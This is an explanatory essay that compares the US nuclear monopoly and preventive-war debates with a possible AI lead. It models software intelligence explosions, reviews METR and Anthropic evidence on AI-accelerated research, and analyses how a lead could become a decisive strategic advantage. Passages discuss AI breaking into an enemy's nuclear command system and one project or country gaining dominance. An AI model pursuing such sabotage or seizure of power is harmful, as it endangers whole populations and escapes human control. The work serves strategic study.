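The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and a government adviser, went further. According to *Life* magazine's obituary, he said in 1950 that if people proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today. He reasoned that war was coming anyway and the enemy was getting stronger, so delay could only make it worse. The conclusion follows if war is certain, but the Cold War ended without the war he expected. If the chance of war was, say, one in five, striking first would have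 replaced a four-in-five chance of peace with a certain catastrophe.

Russell's plan could work only if Stalin believed the threat. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb and spied for the Soviet Union, passed on figures for American uranium and plutonium production. Soviet analysts could use them to estimate how few bombs the United States had. Stalin could also threaten to send his army into western Europe.

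In June 1946 the American government instead offered to disarm under a plan that the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all dangerous atomic activities, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and objected to the inspections and to losing its veto. It would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs, relying only on their promise to disarm later. The talks were deadlocked by the end of the year.

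### How much depended on Truman

Truman disliked the bomb. The day after Nagasaki he ordered that no more be dropped without his permission, and Henry Wallace wrote in his diary that the president hated the thought of killing "all those kids". In May 1948 Truman asked for a war plan without atomic weapons, because they might be illegal by the time a war began or the public might not allow their use for aggression. Forrestal told the Joint Chiefs to ignore the request. That September the National Security Council decided that the armed forces must be ready to use the bomb in a war, but left the decision to the president.

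Truman's scruples were one of several obstacles to a preventive war. The stockpile was too small, Europe was exposed, and the public wanted its soldiers home. NSC 68, a secret review of American strategy in 1950, rejected a first strike because it would probably not force a surrender and because many Americans would find it repugnant. There also seemed to be no hurry, because in March 1948 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could not have a bomb before 1950 and would most likely get one in 1953. The monopoly ended in 1949, so anyone who had planned to act just before its expected end would have been too late.

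A different president would probably have made the same choice. Wallace, who would have succeeded Roosevelt if the Democrats had kept him as vice-president in 1944, was friendlier to the Soviet Union than Truman was. Dwight Eisenhower is a better test, because he had a far larger arsenal. In 1953 he privately wondered whether the country had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment. By the end of 1954 official policy had ruled out starting such a war.

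An elected American government would therefore probably not have started a preventive war, even if events had gone somewhat differently. It was less certain that the bomb would go entirely unused, because that also depended on Stalin. Existing American plans for a general war relied on atomic attack, and such a war could have followed if Soviet troops had shot down the planes supplying Berlin. It also mattered which country had the monopoly. A government like Hitler's, with the same few bombs, would have had fewer scruples and might have kept its economy mobilised until it had enough.

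### What the spies changed

The Soviet bomb of 1949 was a close copy of the American plutonium design, which Fuchs and other spies had described in detail. Historians such as David Holloway estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. It did not save more because Soviet engineers also had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium, and a lack of uranium held them back for years. They also had a better design of their own, which they tested in 1951. Physicists had already learned the most important secret, that a bomb could work, from the bombing of Hiroshima.

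Without the spies, the monopoly might have lasted until 1950 or 1951. In those two years the American stockpile grew from 170 to 438 bombs, passing the 400 that the United States supposedly needed. Espionage therefore ended the monopoly before it would have been strongest, although Truman probably would not have used it.

### Could superintelligence defeat a nuclear deterrent?

A country that gained a large lead in AI would face a harder problem than Truman did, because its main rivals already have nuclear weapons. China, for example, would face an American stockpile of 3,748 warheads, according to the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024).

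Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dan Hendrycks, who wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, are among those who think superintelligence could overcome this obstacle. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how AI might do so, either by finding and destroying an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by designing a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon replies that the other side could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat.

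A simple calculation shows how well such an attack would have to work. Suppose a country has n warheads. A share s of them survives a first strike, and a share g of the survivors gets through the defences. If each warhead's fate is independent of the others', the chance that none lands is

(1 − s × g)ⁿ.

Suppose a country attacks a rival that has 1,000 warheads. If the attack destroys 95 per cent of them and the attacker's defences stop 90 per cent of the rest, about five would still land, and the attacker would have less than a 1 per cent chance of avoiding every warhead. For a 90 per cent chance, each warhead could have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through both the attack and the defences. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, likewise warn that a decisive advantage would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once.

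The calculation depends heavily on whether launches fail independently of one another. An AI that secretly broke into the enemy's command system might stop every launch at once, in which case the number of warheads would hardly matter. But the attacker would have to trust the break-in to work without a realistic test, and one undiscovered backup could ruin the plan. AI might also help the defender hide its weapons.

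Fearon and others add that brilliant ideas must still pass through procurement and production. The monopoly years support this point, since the United States had a working bomb in 1945 but lacked enough cores, assembly teams and trained crews for years afterwards. AI that could run factories and laboratories might shorten such delays, but a missile shield would still need a lot of hardware that rivals could see being built. Rendall and colleagues leave the question open, noting that humans guessing at a superintelligence's methods may be like gorillas trying to imagine how people would defeat them.

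### War before the advantage exists

In the 1940s the United States, which was in the lead, debated a preventive war. With AI, the country that is behind might start one, since it could already have a nuclear arsenal and would fear losing the protection it provides. That fear could be enough to start a war even if the arsenal was safe. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capability is much harder to measure than the number of planes or missiles, so two governments could easily disagree about who is ahead and both expect to win.

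They also give good reasons to doubt that a government would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing data centres in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they think a state that could see a rival's AI improving itself explosively might accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces many of the most advanced chips and China claims the island.

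Other researchers differ widely on the odds of war. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and a RAND team led by Zachary Burdette at the low end. The monopoly years fit the low estimates, since even people who expected a hostile power to get the bomb mostly decided against war. But this period is weak evidence, because the Americans had no reason to think that a Soviet bomb would immediately end their independence.

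### Promising not to use it

A leading country might reduce the danger by convincing rivals that it would never use its advantage to destroy them. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint and see two difficulties. The consequences of breaking a promise may be serious today but small compared with what the country could gain once it is dominant. And the people who make the promise may leave office or change their minds when they have that much power. American voters, for instance, might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival if they benefited.

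The leader could instead make an attack difficult or impossible for itself, but this is technically hard. Patell and Guest discuss measures such as rules in an AI's governing document that protect other countries' sovereignty, and hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities. These measures would also have to cover private companies, because Chinese military researchers have treated Google DeepMind's work as an extension of American state power.

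They are more hopeful when the rival is uncertain, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 40 per cent chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then use it to destroy the rival. The total risk is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. If the rival would go to war over a risk of 8 per cent, a promise that halves the chance of the United States using its advantage this way lowers the total risk to 5 per cent and prevents the war. But if the rival is sure that the advantage is possible and that the United States will get it, the same promise leaves a risk of 25 per cent, and the rival still goes to war.

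A leading country's restraint might prevent a war without ending the arms race. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, but Stalin still built a bomb as fast as he could.

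## How fast AI capability could grow once AI does the research

The American nuclear lead grew only as fast as factories could make plutonium and the Air Force could train crews, and owning a bomb did little to speed up either. But AI systems can write code and run experiments for their own successors, so a developer with the best systems might use them to get further ahead.

If the feedback is strong enough, AI systems that improve AI software could cause a software intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress that doesn't require more computer chips. Chan and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for an acceleration that squeezes years of advances into months or less. They focus on software because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years to design and manufacture.

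### From Good to Yudkowsky and Christiano

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. His argument gives no reason to expect any particular speed.

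*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff of how fast AI capability could grow once AI does the research. In the model, computers start out doubling in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point computer speed in the model becomes infinite.

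Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligent AI, expected faster growth. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quotes his 2008 view that self-improvement would reach superintelligence within weeks of passing a critical point. Bostrom defines a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days. Yudkowsky compared the critical point to the one in the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction died away when each fission caused slightly less than one further fission on average, but grew exponentially once physicists pulled a control rod out a little further and raised that average above one.

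Paul Christiano disagreed in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), arguing that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at research, somebody will build a slightly worse one that will already have sped things up. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, although the world economy has recently taken about twenty years or more to double. Yudkowsky pointed to human evolution, where fairly small changes to an ape's brain eventually led to spacecraft. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to build technology, while AI companies select for useful abilities all the time.

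Christiano and Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff at length in 2021 and had trouble finding anything to bet on, because their predictions for the next few years were similar. They did disagree about whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky put it above 16. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The result slightly favours Yudkowsky, but both had considered it unlikely, and a mathematics contest is poor evidence about how a takeoff would unfold.

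A continuous takeoff can still be very fast. Most recent models assume continuous progress, and the question is whether that progress would speed up or slow down after AI took over the research.

### The feedback loop step by step

These models often start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain the growth of technology. Ord shows how to adapt it to AI.

Let A measure the quality of AI software, for example how much research it can do on a given stock of chips, with A = 1 today. Let L be the amount of research labour. Adding researchers speeds up progress, but they duplicate some of each other's work, so the pace rises in proportion to L^λ, where economists usually take λ (lambda) to be at most 1. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 62 per cent.

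Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and β (beta) measures how quickly. If β is 0.5, the percentage growth rate that a team of fixed size can achieve falls by 29 per cent each time A doubles. Together these give

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β),

where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises and δ (delta) is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. If L stayed the same, percentage growth would slow down.

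Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = k × A^(1+λ−β),

where k = δ × C^λ. Each improvement in the software enlarges the workforce, which adds λ to the exponent, and uses up easy ideas, which subtracts β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if β is larger.

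Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, while Chan and colleagues use it for the returns to research effort, λ/β. Both quantities exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but their values usually differ. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, the exponent is 1.2 and the returns to research effort are 1.4. From here on, r means λ/β.

To see what an exponent of 1.2 implies, suppose that AI does all the research from today and that software starts out improving at a rate of sixfold a year. Then k is the natural logarithm of 6, or 1.79, and the solution is

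A(t) = (1 − 0.358t)^(−5),

with t in years. The percentage growth rate is proportional to A^0.2, so progress is ten times faster than at the start when A reaches 100,000, which takes about 2.5 years. At about 2.8 years the bracket reaches zero and A becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this a vertical asymptote, or a singularity.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The accelerating curve could still fit for a while before some limit stopped it, just as exponential growth describes the early spread of a population well even though the population eventually runs out of food. He also notes that the model strictly describes growth in the number of AI researchers, because A makes them cheaper to run without making them more intelligent. A company could improve their intelligence too, so he treats the result as something of a lower bound.

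### Why the asymptote needs ever shorter generations

The equation assumes that each tiny improvement in the software immediately helps produce the next one. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy a new system before it can benefit from the improvements. Ord argues that modellers have neglected generation time, which is the time one AI system needs to produce its improved successor.

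Suppose the generation time in the example is always three months. Each new system adds 0.565 × A^1.2 to the software's quality, so growth again starts at a rate of sixfold a year.

| Years after full automation | A with steady sixfold growth | A with continuous feedback | A with three-month generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 36 | 550 | 130 |
| 2.5 | 88 | 82,000 | 890 |
| 3 | 216 | Past the asymptote | 11,000 |
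| 4 | 1,296 | Past the asymptote | 27 million |

If every generation takes three months, the asymptote disappears, however large the improvements are. Only a limited number of generations can take place before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is always finite. Ord proves that an asymptote requires infinitely many generations within a finite time. This is possible if each generation takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example, but not every pattern of shrinking generations allows it. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit.

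He also thinks generation times are unlikely to fall close to zero. An AI can rewrite the tools around itself in seconds, but this alone would probably soon stop helping if the underlying model stayed the same. Improving the main training process takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. In the explosion he finds plausible, growth speeds up while AI cuts the generation time, then settles into a much faster exponential once that time cannot fall further. Growth eventually levels off as the software approaches a ceiling set by its hardware, its training data or the basic design of the system.

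An explosion would be little safer without the asymptote. In the table, three-month generations still produce a 27-million-fold improvement within four years. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

### How strong the feedback might be

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025) gives the best-known estimates of r, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9, based on historical data from three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues used the averages of those estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to work out how fast progress might accelerate after full automation.

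Their calculation assumes the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of gains in training efficiency. Each further doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Progress is ten times faster after about eight and a half doublings, which they rounded up to nine. Nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, AI systems would make as much progress in about five weeks as is made in a year at today's pace.

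On the same assumptions, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks and the asymptote arrives roughly two months later. Training a leading model can currently take three months or more. The 17-month figure therefore holds only if companies drastically shorten training or get most of their gains by improving models they have already trained.

The λ value of 1.40 is also odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace of progress by 2.6, when duplicated work should make the gain less than twofold. The ratio of λ to β, r, is easier to estimate than either number separately, so it may be about right even if both are too high. But the speed of an explosion depends on the difference between λ and β. The example with λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5 has almost the same r but took 2.5 years to reach a tenfold speed-up, instead of 17 months.

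The estimates have wide ranges. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent interval includes values of r below 1, and one of those intervals goes down to 0.38. Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 1, so that r is 0.8. If the first doubling again takes 4.5 months, each later one takes 15 per cent longer than the last, and nine doublings take more than six years. Even with this slowdown, progress would still be rapid by ordinary standards.

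Some possible errors would make r too high. Companies were rapidly buying more chips throughout the period the data cover, so some apparent software gains may have depended on extra computing power. The transformer, for example, the design behind today's language models, helps far more at large scale than at small scale. Other errors would make r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run and ignore the possibility that one brilliant researcher can do what any number of mediocre ones cannot. Ho and Whitfill had to measure research labour by counting authors on published papers, which could bias r either way.

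The calculation is cautious in one respect, since it starts from today's pace and assumes no sudden jump when AI takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens to do what would take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though this figure could easily be ten times too high or too low. Leading AI companies employ only thousands. Adding millions of workers would surely speed up research at once, unless they lacked something else they needed.

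### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion requires scientifically implausible rates of growth. He relies partly on evidence that ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

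Defenders of the hypothesis, including Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, reply that an explosion is possible despite falling productivity as long as the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times over the period, while the research effort needed for each doubling itself doubled only about four times, which corresponds to an r of about 5. If each improvement in chips had enlarged the workforce in proportion, the workforce would have grown much faster than the difficulty. But Bloom's team measured all research spending, including equipment, so this r is too high for a case in which only labour grows. The chip industry's history therefore doesn't count against an explosion, though it is weak evidence for one in software.

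Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in computer chess. Ord shows that whether the gains look linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a linear rise in a program's rating means an exponential rise in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. Thorstad's objection still applies to anyone who infers "a thousand times more intelligent" from "a thousand times more efficient" without an argument.

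His other objections concern physical limits and bottlenecks. Few defenders dispute that limits exist. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, but say nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then. If software could improve only tenfold on today's chips, an explosion would end after a little over three doublings, whatever r was at the start.

### Four possible bottlenecks

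Computing power is the most serious of the bottlenecks that Chan and colleagues consider, because AI researchers need it to test their ideas. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms would not solve this problem. They would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion, so companies would train larger models and need larger experiments. The constraint is weaker if researchers can predict the results of large runs from small ones. They already do this to some extent, but small experiments may miss effects that appear only at large scale.

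Training data could also run short. On current trends, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028, and people may be unable to write useful examples for systems that surpass them. Companies have partly avoided these limits in mathematics and programming by letting models attempt problems and learn from automatic checks. Much AI research suits this method, because an AI can change code, run it and see whether it works. The method suits biology less well because laboratory results are slow and noisy.

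Tasks that AI cannot do could limit how much research speeds up. If people still did a tenth of the work at their present speed, research would become at most ten times faster, even if the rest took no time. Davidson and several economists found that automation could in theory cause explosive growth if it kept spreading quickly enough to the remaining tasks. Their model includes improvements in chips as well as software. Nobody has good data on which tasks will remain.

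The last bottleneck is the time spent waiting for experiments. Luuk simulated researchers who search for good ideas among many bad ones. A more intelligent researcher chooses better experiments, but each experiment takes as long as before. A researcher who picked the best available idea 90 per cent of the time could never be more than nine times as fast as one who did so 10 per cent of the time. Even a researcher who always picked the best idea took about 95 times as long when each experiment took 100 times as long, as physical experiments might.

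The ninefold limit follows from how Luuk defined intelligence. The simulated researchers cannot invent a quicker test or run thousands of tests at once, but AI systems might do both. The result is more convincing for drugs and new materials than for AI software, where many experiments finish within hours. Long training runs are the main exception, and they also set Ord's generation time.

### What AI already adds to AI research

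AI systems now do much of the daily work at the companies that build them. Chan and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic that put the share of its approved code written by AI at over 80 per cent by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

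It is harder to say how much this speeds up progress. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It published the results on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main finding, that scores on Anthropic's combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's investigators were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

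METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, which would mean AI alone had raised the pace roughly 1.7-fold. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop) that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure from the public version. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up.

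Other measures from Anthropic suggest much larger gains:

| Measure at Anthropic | Estimated increase | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' own estimates of their productivity with the best internal model | About 12-fold | October 2026 |
| Code merged per person per day | 8-fold | Second quarter of 2026, against 2021–24 |
| Rate of improvement in test scores | 1.9-fold (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Since October 2025, against the earlier trend |

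METR treated the employees' estimates as very weak evidence because they came from quick, informal polls and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies at least a doubling of each researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

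The gap between 12-fold and 1.9-fold is what one would expect if bottlenecks matter, since a researcher who writes code several times faster still has to wait for experiments and compete with colleagues for chips. But these bottlenecks have not stopped the acceleration so far. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the investigators saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, though they had little confidence in this conclusion. They also warned that their index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers easily checked tasks, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years they used for comparison.

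AI could make research two or ten times as fast without causing an explosion, if the pace then stayed constant. To sustain the acceleration, AI systems would have to keep increasing the pace without any growth in human labour or computing power. Chan and colleagues think that AI has not reached that threshold but is probably approaching it. Test scores may not reveal when it does, because, as Ord shows, growth rates that rise for a while are compatible with very different futures. Monthly growth of 10 per cent, then 20, then 30 looks explosive, but if the rate kept rising by the same amount, the growth curve would have no vertical asymptote.

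AI sped up research noticeably while people still directed most of it, as Christiano expected in his old dispute with Yudkowsky. This makes a sudden leap from useless to superhuman research ability less likely, although the later stages could still go very quickly.

### Tasks with clear answers and tasks without them

Another way to track AI research ability is by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole period studied and about every 131 days since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder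 tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

Models did much worse at some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to study next is more like these tasks than like programming, so it may be one of the last parts of AI research to be automated.

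The difference probably has a lot to do with how companies train models. Automatic checks work for code and mathematics, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of four measures of AI capability around the time that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared in 2024. It warns that performance may not have improved as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

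Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes a stronger criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data on how OpenAI and Google employees work with AI, Naam finds that models complete much shorter tasks in messy real projects than in tests. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. This is a good reason not to treat the time horizon as the length of job one can hand to an AI at work. It is less clear that real-world use will stay so far behind, since five months is a short period and Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published enough.

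Ord adds that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system never failed at the kinds of task tested. It might still learn slowly or lack originality.

### Forecasts and how they have fared

Some recent forecasts have been too high and others too low. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR estimated a speedup of close to 2 times for Anthropic, though its own staff had not expected a large acceleration either.

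In early 2026 another forecaster predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. A month later a new model reached about 12 hours, and the forecaster wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The November figure of up to 27 hours comes from a different set of tasks but is close to the original prediction, which suggests that one surprising model was a poor reason to abandon it.

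Forecasts of when AI will do nearly all AI research still differ by years. In February 2026 Kwa used a simple eight-parameter model to predict 99 per cent automation in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. In September Chan and colleagues extrapolated recent trends and projected that by mid-2028 AI systems could complete research projects lasting several months. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. After the November report on Anthropic, Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could delay it.

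The choice of trend accounts for part of the disagreement. A project of 500 working hours would take one person about three months. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the time horizon has to double a little more than four times to reach that length. It would get there in early 2028 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or about a year later at the long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days. Neither calculation allows for the judgement that a real project needs.

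These dates are for when AI takes over the research, but takeoff speed also depends on what happens afterwards. If full automation came in mid-2028 and the central estimates of λ and β were right, progress would be ten times faster by the end of 2029. If it came in 2032 and r were 0.8, progress might jump when the new AI researchers started work, but it would then slow unless companies kept adding chips.

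## How a lead in AI grows or shrinks

Faster AI progress does not by itself give anyone a decisive advantage, because rivals may speed up as much as the leader does. Whether the leader pulls away also depends on how far ahead it starts and how quickly rivals can copy it.

Leads in AI are currently short. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's capability index since January 2026. In cybersecurity they are six to seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A seven-month lead might be large in a fast takeoff, even though it would be small in most industries.

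### Why a few months might be enough

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people thought that in such a world no single project could get far enough ahead to dominate. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30 per cent chance that one project or AI could.

He began with military history, guessing that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He estimated that the Germany of 1939 would have beaten the world's combined forces of 1910 about nine times out of ten. Iron steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. If similar changes happened 10 times faster, a 3-year lead would be as large an advantage as a 30-year lead was then. If they happened 100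 times faster, a lead of less than four months would be enough to give the same advantage.

By this measure, a seven-month lead would equal about six years if progress were ten times faster, and 58 years if it were a hundred times faster. The lead would pass Kokotajlo's 30-year mark once progress was about 50 times faster.

Kokotajlo thought a project could build such a lead without producing more ideas than the rest of the world combined, because it could use everything others published while keeping its own discoveries secret. It would not need to sell its technology right away, since AI companies often lose money for years. He also expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, because people and institutions would still work at their usual speed. Even with spies inside the American bomb project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its own bomb.

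Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery secret, but Kokotajlo thought that secrets leak much more easily from an entire economy than from a single AI project.

The military comparison is the weaker half of the argument. Kokotajlo imagined a whole country travelling back in time with its steelworks, railways and trained army. An AI company 30 years ahead in software would still depend on other people's factories for chips and weapons. Turning a technical lead into a usable force can take years, as the American nuclear monopoly showed.

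### Ideas ahead and years ahead

A few months later, Kokotajlo found a mistake in the other half. He had confused the clock-time lead, which is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present position, with the idea lead, which is the number of discoveries the leader has and the follower lacks.

He explained the difference with two identical cars that accelerate up a motorway ramp, one three seconds after the other. If each gains 3 metres per second of speed every second, the first car is 31.5 metres ahead five seconds after it sets off, and 76.5 metres ahead after ten. The distance keeps growing, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. In the same way, if all projects keep all their ideas secret, the leader's idea lead grows while its clock-time lead stays fixed.

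In practice, AI projects learn a lot from one another. Kokotajlo supposed that the leading project makes 10 per cent of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90 per cent from public research, which speeds up its rival equally. The leader's progress then still pulls slightly further ahead of the rival's, but the time the rival needs to reach the leader's current level shrinks dramatically.

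Suppose the leader knows 90 things the follower doesn't, and the follower learns 30 new things a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If public research then speeds everyone up tenfold, the follower learns 300 things a year and needs less than four months to learn those 90. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need to know 900 things the follower doesn't, instead of 90. Kokotajlo concluded that this would be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

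He withdrew the original argument but still thought its conclusion possible. He thought a company that did 30 per cent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead.

Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but doubted that a company could, since it would lose too much income by refusing to sell its technology. A company would lose less if it could sell access to its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. A government could also pay for a secret project by taxing the rest of a booming economy.

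### One country against the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considered how the leading country might gain a decisive strategic advantage without a military attack, by growing until its economy was far larger than all the others combined.

Countries' economies have recently grown at roughly constant rates. If two economies grow at the same rate, the larger one stays larger by the same factor. Davidson expects this to change after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially any work a person can, and especially once robots can do physical work too. A country could then spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to spend the same way, so growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth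 this much.

His illustration uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y is the size of an economy, Y₀ its size at the start, t the time in years and k a constant that sets how strongly size speeds up growth. At any moment the economy grows at a rate of k × Y. Take k = 0.05, and let the leader start at size 1 and the follower at 0.8:

| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Leader's annual growth rate at that moment |
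|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 5% |
| 10 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 10% |
| 18 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 | 50% |
| 19.8 | 100 | 3.85 | 26 | 500% |

The follower stays exactly five years behind the leader, so its size in year 10 is the leader's size in year 5. The ratio of the leader's size to the follower's rises from 1.25 to 26 only because five years of growth multiply size by much more at the end than at the beginning.

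Kokotajlo's correction and Davidson's argument are therefore compatible. Nobody in the table shares anything, so the clock-time lead stays fixed, as it does for the cars without the wind. When countries share, the clock-time lead shrinks, and the leader's size relative to the follower falls only if the lead shrinks faster than growth speeds up. If growth is steady at a rate g and the lead is L years, the leader is e^(g × L) times as large as the follower. If growth is ten times faster and the lead is a tenth as long, this ratio is unchanged.

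Davidson gives an example with realistic starting figures. At today's growth rate of 3 per cent, a country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than another's is about 14 years ahead. If both economies later double every two years and the lead is still 14 years, the leader's economy will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. But if copying has cut the lead to 14 months, the leader's economy will again be only 50 per cent larger.

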